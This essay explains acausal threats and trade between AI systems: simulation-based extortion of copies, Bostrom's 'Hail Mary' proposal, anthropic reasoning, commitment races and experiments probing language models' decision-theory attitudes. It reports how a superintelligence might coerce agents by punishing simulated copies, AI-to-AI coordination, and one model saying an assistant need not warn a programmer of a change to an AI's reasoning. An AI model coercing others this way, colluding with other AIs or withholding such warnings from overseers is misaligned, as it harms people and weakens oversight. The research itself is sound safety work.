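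This requires B to reproduce an agent and surroundings that it has never observed. Kovařík and colleagues argue that indistinguishable copies are clearly possible for some simple programs. In their example, two donors each submit a program that reads a list of numbers and outputs a donation of up to $100,000. A trusted third party runs the programs in nested simulations, and if the setup has no flaws, neither program can distinguish the real run from a simulated one. A convincing simulation would be much harder to build if the programs could log in to their owners' bank accounts, because the simulator would have to replicate the bank's systems. Kovařík and colleagues also consider the possibility that a sufficiently capable agent could always expose a simulation by running a randomly chosen experiment.

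Inaccurate copies weaken the threat even if they don't realise that they are copies. If only one in ten of B's 99 copies decides as A does, A's choice affects only about ten of them. A should then comply only if *r* is above 0.25, rather than above 0.025.

Running copies of A also uses up B's resources. Suppose B gains 30 units of resources when A complies and uses 1 unit to run each copy. B ends up 21 units ahead if it runs nine copies, but 69 units behind if it runs 99. A can make each copy use more resources by doing a very long calculation before it decides, since B would have to repeat the calculation for every copy. This protects A less if B has so many more resources that running A takes almost none of them.

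B can also learn from an accurate copy whether A will refuse. B gains nothing by punishing a refuser, so if it responds to what it learns, it will leave refusers alone and *r* will be close to zero. A is then in the position of the simulated player who moves first. To threaten a refuser, B must be able to make accurate copies and must also have bound itself to ignore what it learns from them.

B might do this if it fixed its policy before running any copies and expected most agents to comply. Suppose it gains 30 units from each agent that complies and loses 10 from each that refuses. Threatening everyone yields a net gain if more than a quarter of agents comply. B would gain more by reading each agent first and threatening only those that comply, but that would give agents a reason to become refusers. So *r* may be small for an agent that refuses, but it needn't be zero.

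Whether the threat works also depends on what A cares about. If A cares about its copies wherever they are, it has a reason to give in even if it is sure it is the original. If A cares only about its own experiences, the threat works only if A thinks it may be a copy. If A cares only about gardens in the real world, hurting the copies doesn't matter to it.

Kovařík and colleagues make this last point about a case from the philosopher Adam Elga, in which the threat of torture in a simulation is meant to make a villain called Dr. Evil cooperate. They note that the threat doesn't work on an agent that cares only about the real world, even if the agent is in a simulation. They also think it would be natural for an AI's designer to give it such goals. But such an AI could still care about what B does with its own region, so B could threaten it in other ways.

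B may not be the only agent simulating A. Suppose a third agent, C, runs 60 copies of A and punishes them for giving in to B in the same way that B punishes its 99 copies for refusing. If both threats are equally likely to be carried out, A loses 50 + 1,200*r* by complying with B and 1,980*r* by refusing, so A should comply only if *r* is above 0.064. If C runs as many copies as B, A should always refuse.

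A cannot count anyone's copies, and for any demand it can imagine, it can also imagine the opposite one. That is a reason to expect such threats to partly cancel out. They may not cancel completely, because some goals may be more common among agents able to run simulations.

The best-known threat of this kind is Roko's basilisk, named after the user who described it on LessWrong in 2010. In it, a future superintelligence punishes simulated copies of people who foresaw it but didn't help create it. The threat fails because people can't predict such an AI well enough. They would imagine the same threat whether or not a real AI would carry it out, so the AI would gain nothing from punishing anyone. The paperclip-making ASI in *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* doesn't have this problem, because the people in that story can read its code and see that its threat is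 sincere.

### Bostrom's "Hail Mary" proposal

Uncertainty about distant minds can also be a basis for cooperation. In *Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification*, Bostrom (2014) proposed a fallback in case people build a superintelligent AI before they know how to give it good goals. They would make the AI want something that AIs elsewhere in the universe could provide using few resources, so that it would give those AIs some influence over its actions in return. Some of those distant AIs might care about the civilisations that create AIs and use their influence to help people. The AI would have to reason about which distant minds exist and what they want, but it wouldn't have to suspect that it was a simulation.

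Bostrom calls the thing the AI wants a "cookie". It could be a small data file that other superintelligences could guess and make with few resources, but that a civilisation like ours probably wouldn't discover. In his formula, the AI's overall value is *U*₁(1 + *γU*₂), as long as *U*₁ isn't negative. *U*₁ measures success at its main goal, *U*₂ is the share of distant AIs that make a cookie, and *γ* is the weight given to cookies. He also adds a tiny term so that the AI still wants cookies when *U*₁ is zero.

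Suppose the main goal goes wrong and the AI wants to fill 100 billion galaxies with paperclips. If *γ* is 0.1 and no distant AI would otherwise make a cookie, persuading 1 percent of them to make one raises the AI's overall value by 0.1 percent, which is worth about 100 million galaxies to it. Bostrom assumes that the distant AIs capture 1 percent of this gain, that 1 percent of them have any human-friendly values, and that those values have 1 percent of the influence within that group. People would then get 100 galaxies. The paper's figures are a billion galaxies traded and a thousand for people, ten times what its formula gives.

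If the AI cares about the share of superintelligences that make cookies, a distant superintelligence can gain influence by making many copies of itself. Rivals might do the same until the copying wasted as much as they stood to gain. To prevent this, Bostrom suggests counting only AIs that arose independently. If many AIs want cookies, each may also leave the others to make them, so he suggests counting a cookie only if its maker built it specifically to trade with this AI.

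The proposal assumes that acausal trade leads to a generally cooperative outcome, though Bostrom notes that a good future may require this anyway. If hard bargaining is common, an AI that wants cookies gives distant AIs something to withhold. But the formula limits what they can demand, because even if every distant AI makes a cookie, the first AI's overall value is only 10 percent higher than with none. It would therefore never give up more than about 9 percent of its galaxies for cookies.

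The threat against A's copies has no such limit, because the loss from refusing keeps growing with the number of copies. This would change if A limited its concern for its copies. If A never counted their combined losses as more than 200 units, it should comply only if *r* were above 0.25, however many copies B ran.

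## How much weight should agents that cannot be observed receive?

A threat against A's copies matters only if someone may be running them, and A can't check whether anyone is. For any distant agent to matter to A, the universe must be large enough to contain it, there must be enough agents of its kind, and it must both want something that A's policy affects and be able to predict that policy. Astronomy gives some support to the first condition, since the universe probably extends far beyond what anyone can observe. The number of agents depends on how often intelligence arises, which nobody knows. A can judge their goals and ability to predict only by general reasoning about what evolution and engineering tend to produce.

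Strong evidence for one condition does little to support the others. Suppose A gives the four conditions probabilities of 90, 80, 10 and 1 percent, each assuming that the ones before it hold. The probability that all four hold is then about 0.07 percent. If A became certain of the first condition, that the universe is vast, this would rise only to 0.08 percent.

The last figure, 1 percent, could be the share of distant agents that can predict A or the chance that such prediction is possible at all. If it is the share, a vast universe almost certainly contains many agents that can predict A. If it is the chance, probably none can, however many agents there are.

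### Self-sampling and self-indication

Philosophers also disagree about what A can infer from its own existence. Suppose A thinks there is a 50% chance that a simulator is running nine indistinguishable copies of it. If the simulator exists, ten agents are in A's situation; otherwise, only A is.

Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), an agent should reason as if it were randomly selected from the observers that actually exist within some reference class. If the class is all agents in A's situation, it has at least one member whether or not the simulator exists, so the odds that the simulator exists stay even. A's chance of being a copy is then half of nine tenths, or 0.45.

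Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), an agent should reason as if it were picked at random from all the observers that might exist. A might occupy any of eleven equally likely positions, one without the simulator and ten with it. Nine of the eleven are copies, so A has an 82 percent chance of being a copy. The probability that the simulator exists rises from 50 to 91 percent, although A has observed only its own existence.

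An awkward consequence of SSA is that the answer depends on who belongs to the reference class. If the class also includes 90 agents who know that they aren't in A's situation, A's chance of being a copy rises from 0.45 to 0.81. *Anomalous Observers in the Subjectively Identical Reference Class* (Schneider 2013) finds no clear reason why a class that includes simulations should exclude computers replaying old simulations, tapes that merely store them, or even abstract mathematical functions.

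In Bostrom's Presumptuous Philosopher case, physicists are about to test whether the universe contains a trillion observers or a trillion trillion trillion. A philosopher tells them not to bother, because SIA already makes the larger universe about a trillion trillion times more likely. Many people take this as a refutation of SIA, but *SIA > SSA, part 4* (Carlsmith 2021) defends the philosopher.

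*That is not dead which can eternal lie* (2017), a paper on whether advanced civilisations might lie dormant until the universe is colder, argues that SIA should lead people to expect aliens, because a universe with aliens has more observers. But SIA favours worlds with more agents in our own situation, and an alien who knows it is an alien isn't in that situation. SIA therefore doesn't favour a universe containing a billion alien civilisations and one A over a universe containing only A. It does favour universes large enough to contain many agents like A, and those where someone simulates A. The paper adds that both SIA and SSA may support the view that we are in a simulation of history.

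### Counting the copies twice

The choice between these rules can decide whether A gives in to a threat. Suppose the simulator, if it exists, always takes 20 units from each copy that refuses its demand, while the original loses 50 units if it complies. If A cares only about itself and uses SSA, it loses 27.5 units on average by complying and 9 by refusing, so it refuses. If it uses SIA instead, it loses 9.1 on average by complying and 16.4 by refusing, so it complies.

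An agent that cares about all its copies has a further problem if it follows EDT. Paul Christiano illustrated this in *EDT with updating double counts* with a bet on a mathematical statement that an agent thinks is 50 percent likely to be true. A calculator that is right 99 percent of the time reports that the statement is true. The agent can then take a bet that wins $1 if the statement is true and loses $1,000 if it is false. This is a terrible bet for an agent that is 99 percent confident.

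But suppose the universe contains *N* copies of the agent with calculators of their own, and it cares about their total winnings. If the statement is true, 0.99*N* copies saw the same answer and will bet as the agent does. If it is false, only 0.01*N* did. The agent therefore calculates its expected gain as

0.99 × 0.99*N* − 0.01 × 0.01*N* × 1,000 ≈ 0.88*N* dollars,

and takes the bet. It has used the calculator's answer once to form its belief and again to count the copies that will bet with it. Christiano's remedy is to skip the first step. With the original 50 percent, the expected result is a loss of about 4.5*N* dollars, and the agent declines.

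The table applies this to the threat. It shows how probable the simulator must be, before any updating, for complying to be better.

| How A decides | Complying is better if the simulator's probability is above |
|---|---|
| Cares only about itself, uses SSA | 79% |
| Cares only about itself, uses SIA | 28% |
| Cares about every copy, doesn't update | 28% |
| Cares about every copy, follows EDT and updates by SIA | 3.7% |

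With double counting, A gives in to a simulator that it thought only 4 percent likely to exist. A commenter on Christiano's post described how an agent could fool itself in the same way. The agent spends $10 meant for charity on a lottery ticket with a 1 percent chance of winning $100, and plans to make 1,000 copies of itself in the same state of mind if it wins. Under SIA, it then assigns a 91 percent probability to finding that it has won, so it values the ticket at $91 instead of $1.

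DiGiovanni defended the combination of EDT and such updating in *In defense of anthropically updating EDT*. He discusses bets offered to Sleeping Beauty, who wakes once if a coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and doesn't remember the first waking during the second. Before going to sleep, she takes a bet that pays slightly over $15 on heads and loses slightly under $15 on tails. Each time she wakes, she can take another that loses slightly under $20 on heads and pays slightly over $5 on tails. If she follows EDT and SIA, she accepts every time and loses nearly $5 whichever way the coin lands.

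DiGiovanni replied that Beauty would commit to refusing the later bets if she could do so before the experiment. If she has no such chance, she has reason to think tails more likely when she wakes, and she should act on it. He also objected to choosing a rule for forming beliefs by how well it fits a decision theory. The double counting arises only for agents that follow EDT and care about others in their situation, and what an agent believes about the world shouldn't depend on its ethics.

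Even if he is right about belief, his reply implies that Beauty does better by committing to her choices before she wakes. An agent that reasons as he recommends would likewise have a reason to commit to a response to simulators before it considers what its own existence implies about them. Christiano's agent has no such reason, because it always evaluates its choices with the original probabilities.

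### Deciding without the probabilities

Armstrong (2011), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, tried to avoid the dispute between SSA and SIA. Under anthropic decision theory, an agent uses only the probability an outsider would give to each possible world. It then considers that its copies will decide as it does, and how much it cares about them.

Suppose that at each waking, someone offers Beauty a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. If she adds up the gains from all her wakings, buying at £*x* gains her £2(1 − *x*) on tails and loses her £*x* on heads, so she should pay up to two thirds of a pound. If she cares about the average gain per waking, she compares 1 − *x* with *x* and pays at most half a pound. She acts like a believer in SIA in the first case and in SSA in the second, though in both she knows that the coin was fair. A selfish Beauty could have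 either limit, depending on whether she identifies with a particular body or with whoever has her state of mind.

Armstrong's treatment of the Presumptuous Philosopher is similar. A selfish philosopher bets at even odds, because he gains nothing from his counterparts' winnings in the larger universe. One who wants to maximise everyone's total winnings accepts enormous odds, because far more counterparts win if the universe is large. In the threat against A, an agent that cares about the total and one that cares about the average assign the same probability to the simulator existing. If that probability is one half, the first agent complies because its expected total loss is 90 units if it refuses and 50 if it complies. The second refuses because its expected average loss is 9 units if it refuses and 27.5 if it complies.

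This settles how A should coordinate with its copies, but not how it should bargain with B. Armstrong proposes that agents that differ look for "self-confirming linkings", beliefs about how their decisions are related that come true if both agents hold them. In the demand game, "we will each claim $5" is such a belief, but so is "A will claim $8 and B will claim $2". Armstrong notes that agents that disagree about who should get most of the gains need a fair way to divide them, and he assumes that one exists.

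### Reasons to discount distant agents

B may be unable to predict A. Suppose A's claim depends on twenty details of its history, each of which could equally well have gone the other way. B's chance of guessing them all is about one in a million. B could simulate every version of A, but it would then know only how common each claim is among them. If A's claim isn't correlated with those of the other versions, changing it would alter B's estimate by about one part in a million, so A gains almost nothing by committing. The proportions may still be enough for B to choose a policy towards agents like A.

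Threats from distant agents also resemble Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger promises something so enormous that an agent maximising expected value hands over its wallet, however little it believes him. The expected loss from refusing B grows with the number of copies, unless larger threats are correspondingly less likely. If the probability of a simulator halves whenever the number of copies doubles, the expected loss stays the same. SIA makes the problem worse for an agent that also follows EDT, because the agent counts the copies twice and the probability must fall about fourfold with each doubling to keep the expected loss constant.

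Opposite demands may cancel out, but if the stakes are large, they have to cancel almost exactly. Suppose A has a 1.1 in 1,000 chance of losing a million units if it refuses one threatener, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing the same amount if it complies with another. The expected losses differ by 100 units, twice what A gives up by complying. In the discussion of his post *Cluelessness*, DiGiovanni denied that ignorance justifies treating unknown benefits and harms as exactly balanced. If an agent thinks of a new possibility, it should also change its view of those it hasn't yet thought of, which would upset any balance. His critic welcomed this, because it implied that agents have some information to use.

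DiGiovanni also has a broader objection, about possibilities that an agent can't list. Calculating an expected value requires knowing what might happen, and people are unaware of many possible consequences of their actions. In *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, DiGiovanni (2025) addresses people who give weight to all consequences, however distant. He proposes that they evaluate strategies with a form of expected value that allows for unawareness. This expected value is imprecise because so little constrains the weight of the possibilities they are unaware of, and he argues that it can't rank one strategy above another.

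This problem remains even if distant agents probably don't matter. Suppose A is 90 percent sure that they are irrelevant, in which case committing early lowers its payoff by 1 unit because it loses flexibility. If they matter, A knows only that committing changes its payoff by between −50 and +100 units. The expected change is then between −5.9 and +9.1 units, so A still can't tell whether to commit.

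Critics have objected that DiGiovanni doesn't clearly separate decisions we understand well enough to trust our best guess from those we don't. Others hold that a rational agent should always have exact probabilities. DiGiovanni's argument is also weaker for an agent that cares only about its own surroundings. But if the argument is right, it counts equally against the claim that commitment is worthwhile and the claim that ignoring distant agents is safe.

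### Cooperation through correlation

Oesterheld (2017), in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, drew a more hopeful conclusion from the possibility of distant agents. If an agent takes the values of other civilisations into account, agents elsewhere that reason the same way probably take its values into account too. This idea, now called evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL), combines Hofstadter's superrationality with the view that the universe is very large. Oesterheld argues that people can get at least weak evidence about what distant agents value, and that people should promote cooperation, moral pluralism and moral reflection.

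In 2024, Chi Nguyen and others who work on ECL answered several objections to it, including that it is a Pascal's mugging. They argued that neither a large universe nor the relevance of correlated choices is especially unlikely. They also argued that even if A has only a one in a thousand chance of influencing any particular agent, it will almost certainly influence many of a million agents if the chances are independent.

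The argument fails if the chances are not independent. If A doubts that acausal influence exists at all, then A probably influences nobody, and a larger universe doesn't make influence more likely. Nguyen and her colleagues accept that relying on ECL would be Pascalian for someone nearly certain of CDT, though they don't think such certainty is justified. The same distinction applies to threats. A can be confident that some agents are unusually good at prediction if this skill varies between agents, but not if A doubts that anyone could predict strangers in such detail.

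They also answered the worry about unknown consequences. If A's choices are evidence about distant agents, they are evidence whether or not A takes part in ECL, so ignoring the subject wouldn't remove A's unforeseen influence. This is a good reply to anyone who considers ECL uniquely uncertain, but it doesn't answer DiGiovanni, who applies his argument to other altruistic projects as well.

Unlike acausal trade, ECL depends on correlation rather than reciprocity. A doesn't offer B terms, and B doesn't have to check what A did. The agent A helps need not be the one that helps A. Suppose A's choice influences B's, B's influences C's, and C's influences A's. Nguyen and her colleagues think A should help C. If B reasons the same way, it helps the agent that influences it, which is A.

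Agents still have to work out what counts as helping, since they have different options and may disagree about what doing nothing would mean. Nguyen and her colleagues mention unpublished work arguing that this problem makes ECL irrelevant, but they hope that agents can adopt a general policy of benefiting the combined values of everyone who cooperates in this way. Combining values requires weights. If A has 80 percent of the resources, it may want gardens to count for 80 percent, while B may want each agent to count equally. This is a bargaining problem again, though less dangerous than the demand game. If A gives a fifth of its region to libraries and B gives half of its own to gardens, each still benefits the other, and neither punishes the other for using different weights.

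Estimates of how much ECL matters are guesses. Oesterheld estimates that acting on it is worth as much, by his own values, as multiplying his resources and those of similar agents who share his values by 1.5 to 5. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which published his paper, says in its *Overview* of the subject that ECL isn't currently one of its research priorities.

### Acausal normalcy

Andrew Critch thinks people worry too much about deals between two distant civilisations. In his account of "acausal normalcy", agents do better to ask what distant agents in general would value or tolerate than to bargain with them one at a time. He compares this to what moral philosophers already do. Each agent has some influence on the resulting norms, including by refusing certain kinds of trade. He suggests that respect for boundaries is a likely norm, such as getting another civilisation's consent before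 filling its surroundings with copies of one's own.

Critch argues that agents can reach such norms by reasoning about one another, without costly nested simulations. He relies on a result in logic called Payor's Lemma. Let *x* be the statement that every agent in a group follows some norm, and suppose each agent has a rule to follow it if the agent can prove the sentence "if *x* is provable, then *x* is true". The argument then runs as follows:

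1. If *x* is true, the sentence is true as well, since its conclusion holds.
2. A proof of *x* would therefore provide a proof of the sentence.
3. A proof of the sentence would lead every agent to follow the norm, which would make *x* true.
4. So if *x* is provable, it is true. This is the sentence itself, and the agents have now proved it.
5. By their rule, they all follow the norm.

However, the agents must know one another's rules, and the proof works for any norm. If A and B both apply the rule to "A takes $8 and B takes $2", they will follow that norm as reliably as they would follow an equal split. The lemma shows how agents can rely on a norm they all already have a rule for, but it doesn't explain how they come to have rules for the same norm.

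A wider society could still make aggressive commitments less attractive. Suppose B can get 3 extra units by claiming 8 from A instead of 5, but it also trades with ten other agents, each worth 5 units to it. If each of the ten has a more than 6 percent chance of refusing to deal with bullies, B loses more than it gains on average. With a hundred partners, the threshold falls to 0.6 percent. But the partners have to predict how B treats A, and they lose their own trade with B when they refuse. One reader of Critch's argument pointed out that very powerful agents have less need of anyone's cooperation. Critch doubts that AI systems would automatically discover and obey these norms.

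He also expects the norms to allow civilisations time to work out what they endorse, since almost everyone would prefer to discover the norms before having to follow them. If so, thinking slowly is less risky for an agent. This depends on most distant agents being willing to wait, but an agent that binds itself after ten steps of reasoning does so before it can learn that it should wait.

### Committing early or waiting

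Giving distant agents more weight doesn't by itself favour committing early. In the earlier example, followers are equally likely to make up 20 or 80 percent of the population, so committing to 8 of the ten units is worth 4 on average and staying flexible is worth 3.5. If A can find out which figure is right before deciding, it should commit only if the figure is 80 percent. That policy is worth 4.5 on average.

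The danger is that A may discover a hard claim while it is finding out, and settle for 2. Waiting is better than committing at once if the chance of this is below 20 percent. That threshold does not depend on how much weight A gives distant agents, because the weight scales all these payoffs equally. The weight matters only when A compares these payoffs with things outside the bargain, such as the flexibility it would lose at home. An agent that gives distant agents very little weight has little reason to bind itself because of them.

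ECL gives agents a separate reason to hurry. Nguyen and her colleagues suggest that some commitments to cooperate may have to come early, because A's choice is no longer evidence about B's once A knows what B will do. In the example of gardens and libraries, each agent would commit to using its whole region for the other's goal, and each would get 3 units instead of 1 if both made that commitment.

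The generous commitment is also risky, because if A gives its region away while B keeps its whole region for libraries, B gets 4 units and A gets nothing. A should commit to giving only if there is more than a one-in-three chance that B's choice mirrors A's, assuming that B would otherwise keep everything.

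## What do experiments show about how AI systems reason in such cases?

How an agent responds to distant agents depends on its decision theory, and researchers can ask AI systems about theirs. Most of the evidence comes from language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. In December 2024, Oesterheld, Cooper, Kodama, Nguyen and Perez published a dataset, now called DTBench, of questions about Newcomb-like problems, in which an agent's choice is evidence about what similar agents do. According to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, the dataset contains 537 multiple-choice questions, and Oesterheld wrote most of them.

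Of these questions, 407 test capability and have a correct answer. For example, one might describe a scenario and ask what CDT recommends, which a model can answer correctly even if it would not follow CDT itself. The other 130 test attitudes, for instance by asking what the model would do in the same scenario. Decision theorists disagree about the right answers to these, so researchers only record whether each answer fits EDT, CDT, both or neither.

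The researchers found that models with higher capability scores also sided with EDT more often. Perhaps all models lean equally towards EDT, but weaker ones often fail to work out what it recommends. To test this, they compared capability and attitude questions about the same scenario. A model's overall capability still predicted its attitude after they allowed for how well it understood that scenario, so this explanation was at best incomplete.

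### Judging arguments without an answer key

The capability questions have become too easy for the best models. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 gets 98 percent right, compared with 40 percent for random guessing. But knowing what causal decision theory (CDT) recommends is only a small part of deciding whether to make a binding commitment. An agent must also judge arguments that no experiment can settle, such as those about what distant agents are like.

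The Conceptual Reasoning Index combines DTBench's capability questions with two tests of this broader skill. In the first, which makes up 60 percent of the index, models rate 1,461 arguments against 560 texts on subjects such as philosophy and AI risk, and their ratings are compared with those of human experts. *Conceptual reasoning dataset v0.1 available* offered other researchers an earlier version of this test, which used seven criteria, including strength, centrality and correctness. DTBench and a consistency test make up 20 percent each. A model fails a consistency question if, for example, it gives "A and B" a higher probability than A alone.

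In August 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 5, scored 73.6 on a scale where 0 means random guessing. Scores have risen roughly in a straight line since late 2024. The experts disagree somewhat with one another, so even a perfect judge of arguments would score only about 85 on the first part and 91 overall. Models therefore know the standard decision theories almost perfectly but still fall well short of the experts at judging the arguments for and against them.

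### Why do stronger models side against CDT?

Also in August 2026, Nguyen and her colleagues reported an almost perfect correlation between capability and rejection of CDT among Anthropic's models. The table shows how a model's preference against CDT correlates with three other measures. A value of 1 would mean that the preference and the other measure rise together in a straight line.

| | Anthropic's models | OpenAI's models |
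|---|---|---|
| **DTBench capability score** | 0.97 | 0.55 |
| **TextArena, a separate measure of capability** | 0.95 | 0.44 |
| **Release date** | 0.97 (flagship models only) | 0.45 |

The correlation with DTBench capability is 0.8 across all companies' models and 0.78 without Anthropic's, so Claude alone doesn't explain it.

These figures don't show that understanding decision theory leads a model to reject CDT. Anthropic's newer flagship models are also more capable, so anything else that changed steadily between releases could produce the same pattern. Newer models may have learned from more text written on LessWrong or influenced by it. In a 2013 survey of that forum's users, about nine times as many favored taking one box in Newcomb's problem as favored taking both. Other companies may also have trained their models on Claude's output.

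The models may also be deferring to experts. In one reader's test, Claude Fable 5 took both boxes by default, but took only one when told to ignore the consensus among philosophers. An answer that changes this easily is weak evidence of what the model would do if something were at stake.

The attitude score also does little to distinguish EDT from functional decision theory (FDT), a close relative of updateless decision theory, and the difference matters for commitment races. *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a review of Anthropic's safety report on an earlier model, argued that the trend was towards FDT rather than EDT. DTBench's developers replied that the two theories almost always agree on its questions, so the results fit either reading. They also found 17 questions on which Claude Opus 4.7 did not fully agree with EDT. EDT and FDT give the same answer on 13 of these, so a leaning towards FDT could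 not explain those disagreements.

They left out another 16 questions that mix decision theory with something else. In one, an assistant notices that a program will make an AI behave more in line with CDT, and the question is whether the assistant must warn the programmer. Claude Opus 4.7 answered no all four times. That counts as a CDT answer, but it may have answered no only because the warning seemed unnecessary.

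Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each chose FDT 100 times out of 100 when asked directly which decision theory is correct. But few of DTBench's questions test whether a model would follow FDT when EDT recommends something different. An updateless agent may refuse a demand that an EDT agent would accept, so a high score for agreeing with EDT doesn't show whether a model would be a follower. The developers plan to add questions that measure updatelessness separately.

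### Training a model towards CDT

The 2026 paper *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* tested whether training can change these attitudes. It used reinforcement learning (RL), which makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned it a high reward. Moonshot AI's language model Kimi K2.6 was trained on 32 versions of the prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself. In one version, two market stalls must each hold the standard price or slash it. Each gets 1 point if both hold and 0 if both slash. If only one slashes, it gets 2 points and the other loses 1.

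For each version, the model made 16 attempts at every training step, and the researchers scored each attempt by its average result against the other 15. Suppose 12 attempts cooperate and four defect. A cooperator then scores (11 − 4)/15, or about 0.47, while a defector scores 24/15, or 1.6. Defectors lead by about 1.13 points whatever the mix, so training always reinforces defection. But the group's average score equals the share of attempts that cooperate, so it falls from 1 towards 0 as defection spreads.

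A commenter showed that the same thing would happen in Newcomb's problem. Suppose a model takes one box with probability *p*, and each attempt earns a reward of 10*p*, minus 1 if the model takes one box on that attempt. If *p* is 0.9, one-boxing earns 8 and two-boxing earns 9, so training reinforces two-boxing and lowers *p*. At 0.1, one-boxing earns 0 and two-boxing earns 1. Both rewards are lower than before, but two-boxing still earns more.

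This training also changed what Kimi said about decision theory in general, which was less predictable. After 70 steps, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely to call CDT the correct theory. On DTBench's attitude questions, 24 answers moved from EDT to CDT and two moved the other way. But the effect depended heavily on how the questions were asked.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| **Says cooperating with a twin is irrational** | 0 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
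| **Says LessWrong's advice on the twin dilemma is irrational** | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| **Prefers CDT after reading about the LessWrong survey** | 12% | 25% |

The usual advice on LessWrong is to cooperate, so the first two results contradict each other. Mentioning LessWrong seems to have led the trained model to reason its way back to cooperation. The model had learned to defect and to justify defecting in some contexts, but it had not consistently adopted causal decision theory (CDT).

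The researchers chose a setup that would produce the effect with few resources, and they don't have a good estimate of how large it would be in commercial training. Companies may instead reward a team of copies for their joint result, which favours cooperation. If commercial training did push models strongly towards CDT, the trend among Claude models would be puzzling. One of DTBench's developers took that trend as evidence that companies don't yet do much training of the relevant kind.

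A shift towards CDT could reduce the danger of commitment races, because CDT agents mostly ignore distant agents' offers and threats, or increase it, because they have a strong reason to bind themselves early against nearby rivals. One commenter on the Kimi experiment saw the push towards CDT as one of the few features of RL that make AI safer by default. Another noted that coordination between AIs is itself a safety concern.

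### Mistaking a stranger for a copy

Kimi was playing against a copy of itself, but distant agents would rarely be exact copies. *Evaluating Prediction in Acausal Mixed-Motive Settings* (Chan, 2025) studies prediction between agents that have partly conflicting interests and no communication or other causal contact.

In a comment on another researcher's work, Chan argued that similarity alone may not be enough for cooperation. Some recent models consider superrationality when they face a game, which seems to help them at least avoid betraying identical copies. Cooperation between different models requires further, possibly quite advanced, abilities. A model that simply expects others to reason as it does may cooperate with one that doesn't and be exploited. Chan saw some evidence that OpenAI's GPT-5 is vulnerable to this.

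In the Kimi experiment, a model that overestimates how often its opponent mirrors its choice could lose points by cooperating. If the opponent mirrors the model with probability *c* and otherwise chooses independently, cooperating changes the model's average payoff by 2*c* − 1 points. A model that puts *c* at 0.9 expects to gain 0.8 points by cooperating, but if *c* is actually 0.2, it loses 0.6 points on average.

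In the demand game, a model that overestimates how similarly its opponent reasons would claim $5, expecting the opponent to do the same, and get nothing if the opponent claimed $8. DTBench can't measure this risk well, because its capability questions mostly concern accurate predictions of the model's own behaviour or interactions with copies and near copies. A model could answer all of them correctly and still be unable to judge how closely an unfamiliar agent's reasoning resembled its own.

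### Would a mistaken attitude correct itself?

In a funding proposal on Manifund, a website for charitable grants, Nguyen, Oesterheld and Cooper argue that a more intelligent AI will not necessarily notice and fix flaws in its decision theory. A CDT agent judges a change to its own decision theory by what the change would cause, so it turns itself into the "son-of-CDT" described earlier and may stay that way however intelligent it becomes. They add that agents with other decision theories would also try to preserve theirs.

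Attitudes might also spread through conversation. Few people have firm views about decision theory, and it is easier to ask a language model than an expert. Early models that favoured CDT could therefore influence what people think, and people could then train later models to share those views. The Center on Long-Term Risk also holds that these attitudes don't correct themselves, and it wants to study how they might affect whether future AIs use safe Pareto improvements (SPIs), changes to bargaining that leave no party worse off.

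The argument assumes that an AI would use its current decision theory to judge possible replacements. But people change their minds about decision theory by considering arguments, and an AI that reasons well about philosophy might too. Some critics consider this a minor problem compared with AI systems seizing power, and think an AI that can modify itself might solve it before anyone could exploit it.

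The experiments don't settle whether attitudes correct themselves. The trend among Claude models comes from comparing separate models that Anthropic trained at different times, so it doesn't show one model's attitudes changing. Researchers changed Kimi's attitudes with a fairly small amount of training, so that change wasn't self-correction either. A more direct test would be to tell the trained model what had happened to it and see whether its attitudes moved back, as a reader suggested.

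The Manifund proposal was for work at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The team aimed to make AI systems harder to exploit and better at cooperating. It planned to write training data, instructions for the people who rate models' answers, and system prompts, and to persuade AI companies to use them. It also planned to train models on games such as the prisoner's dilemma and measure whether their stated opinions changed, much as in the later Kimi experiment.

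Thomas Larsen, who helped fund the project, called it very promising but worried that the team might make no progress because the subject is so difficult, and that any progress it made might do harm rather than good. The second worry is reasonable because an AI that takes acausal influence seriously can cooperate with distant agents but may also give in to threats that a CDT agent would ignore. The proposal's list of possible future work includes ways to reduce a related danger, that AI systems will learn or reveal harmful information about acausal interactions.

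The team later focused on conceptual reasoning, partly because it hopes to use AI assistants to study acausal interactions. Better assistants would also help with many other problems, so this work could be useful even if acausal interactions turn out not to matter.

### Testing what models would commit to

Tests by the Center on Long-Term Risk come closer to commitment itself. It wants to find clear cases in which a model makes or recommends an irreversible commitment that would rule out SPIs, including when a user asks for one. It also plans to test whether models:

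- suggest SPIs when they would clearly help;
- understand and reason correctly about them;
- recognise which questions about them experts still dispute;
- look for relevant information before a high-stakes commitment, if they have the time and tools to do so.

The planned tests start with conversations, then move to negotiations between AI agents that delegate to other agents, and then to more elaborate simulations, including a version of the board game Diplomacy. The researchers also want to see whether models behave better if they are first given material explaining SPIs. *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning* (DiGiovanni, 2026) describes how to run the tests and what should count as an unambiguous failure.

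The center expects that clear failures may occur in only a small fraction of high-stakes cases, and it doesn't know how well results from current models will apply to later ones. Correcting the failures could also backfire. A model that learned to distrust all early commitments might adopt a surrogate goal too late for it to work. The center therefore focuses on specific mistakes rather than trying to make models more cautious about bargaining in general.

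None of these experiments has shown a race to commit among agents that cannot communicate. DTBench records what a model says about a scenario, and a model that endorses early commitment in a multiple-choice test may not bind itself when it has the chance. Kimi's choices did affect its training, but it could not commit to a choice early or bind a successor.

To observe such a race, an experiment would have to give each model a way to bind itself, let it choose when to do so, and keep the models from exchanging messages. It would also need a comparison group in which the models couldn't predict each other. If models committed just as early in that group, their early commitment must have a cause other than the hope of being predicted. Poulsen and Roos could make a similar comparison among people because they controlled whether player A knew that player B had refused to look.
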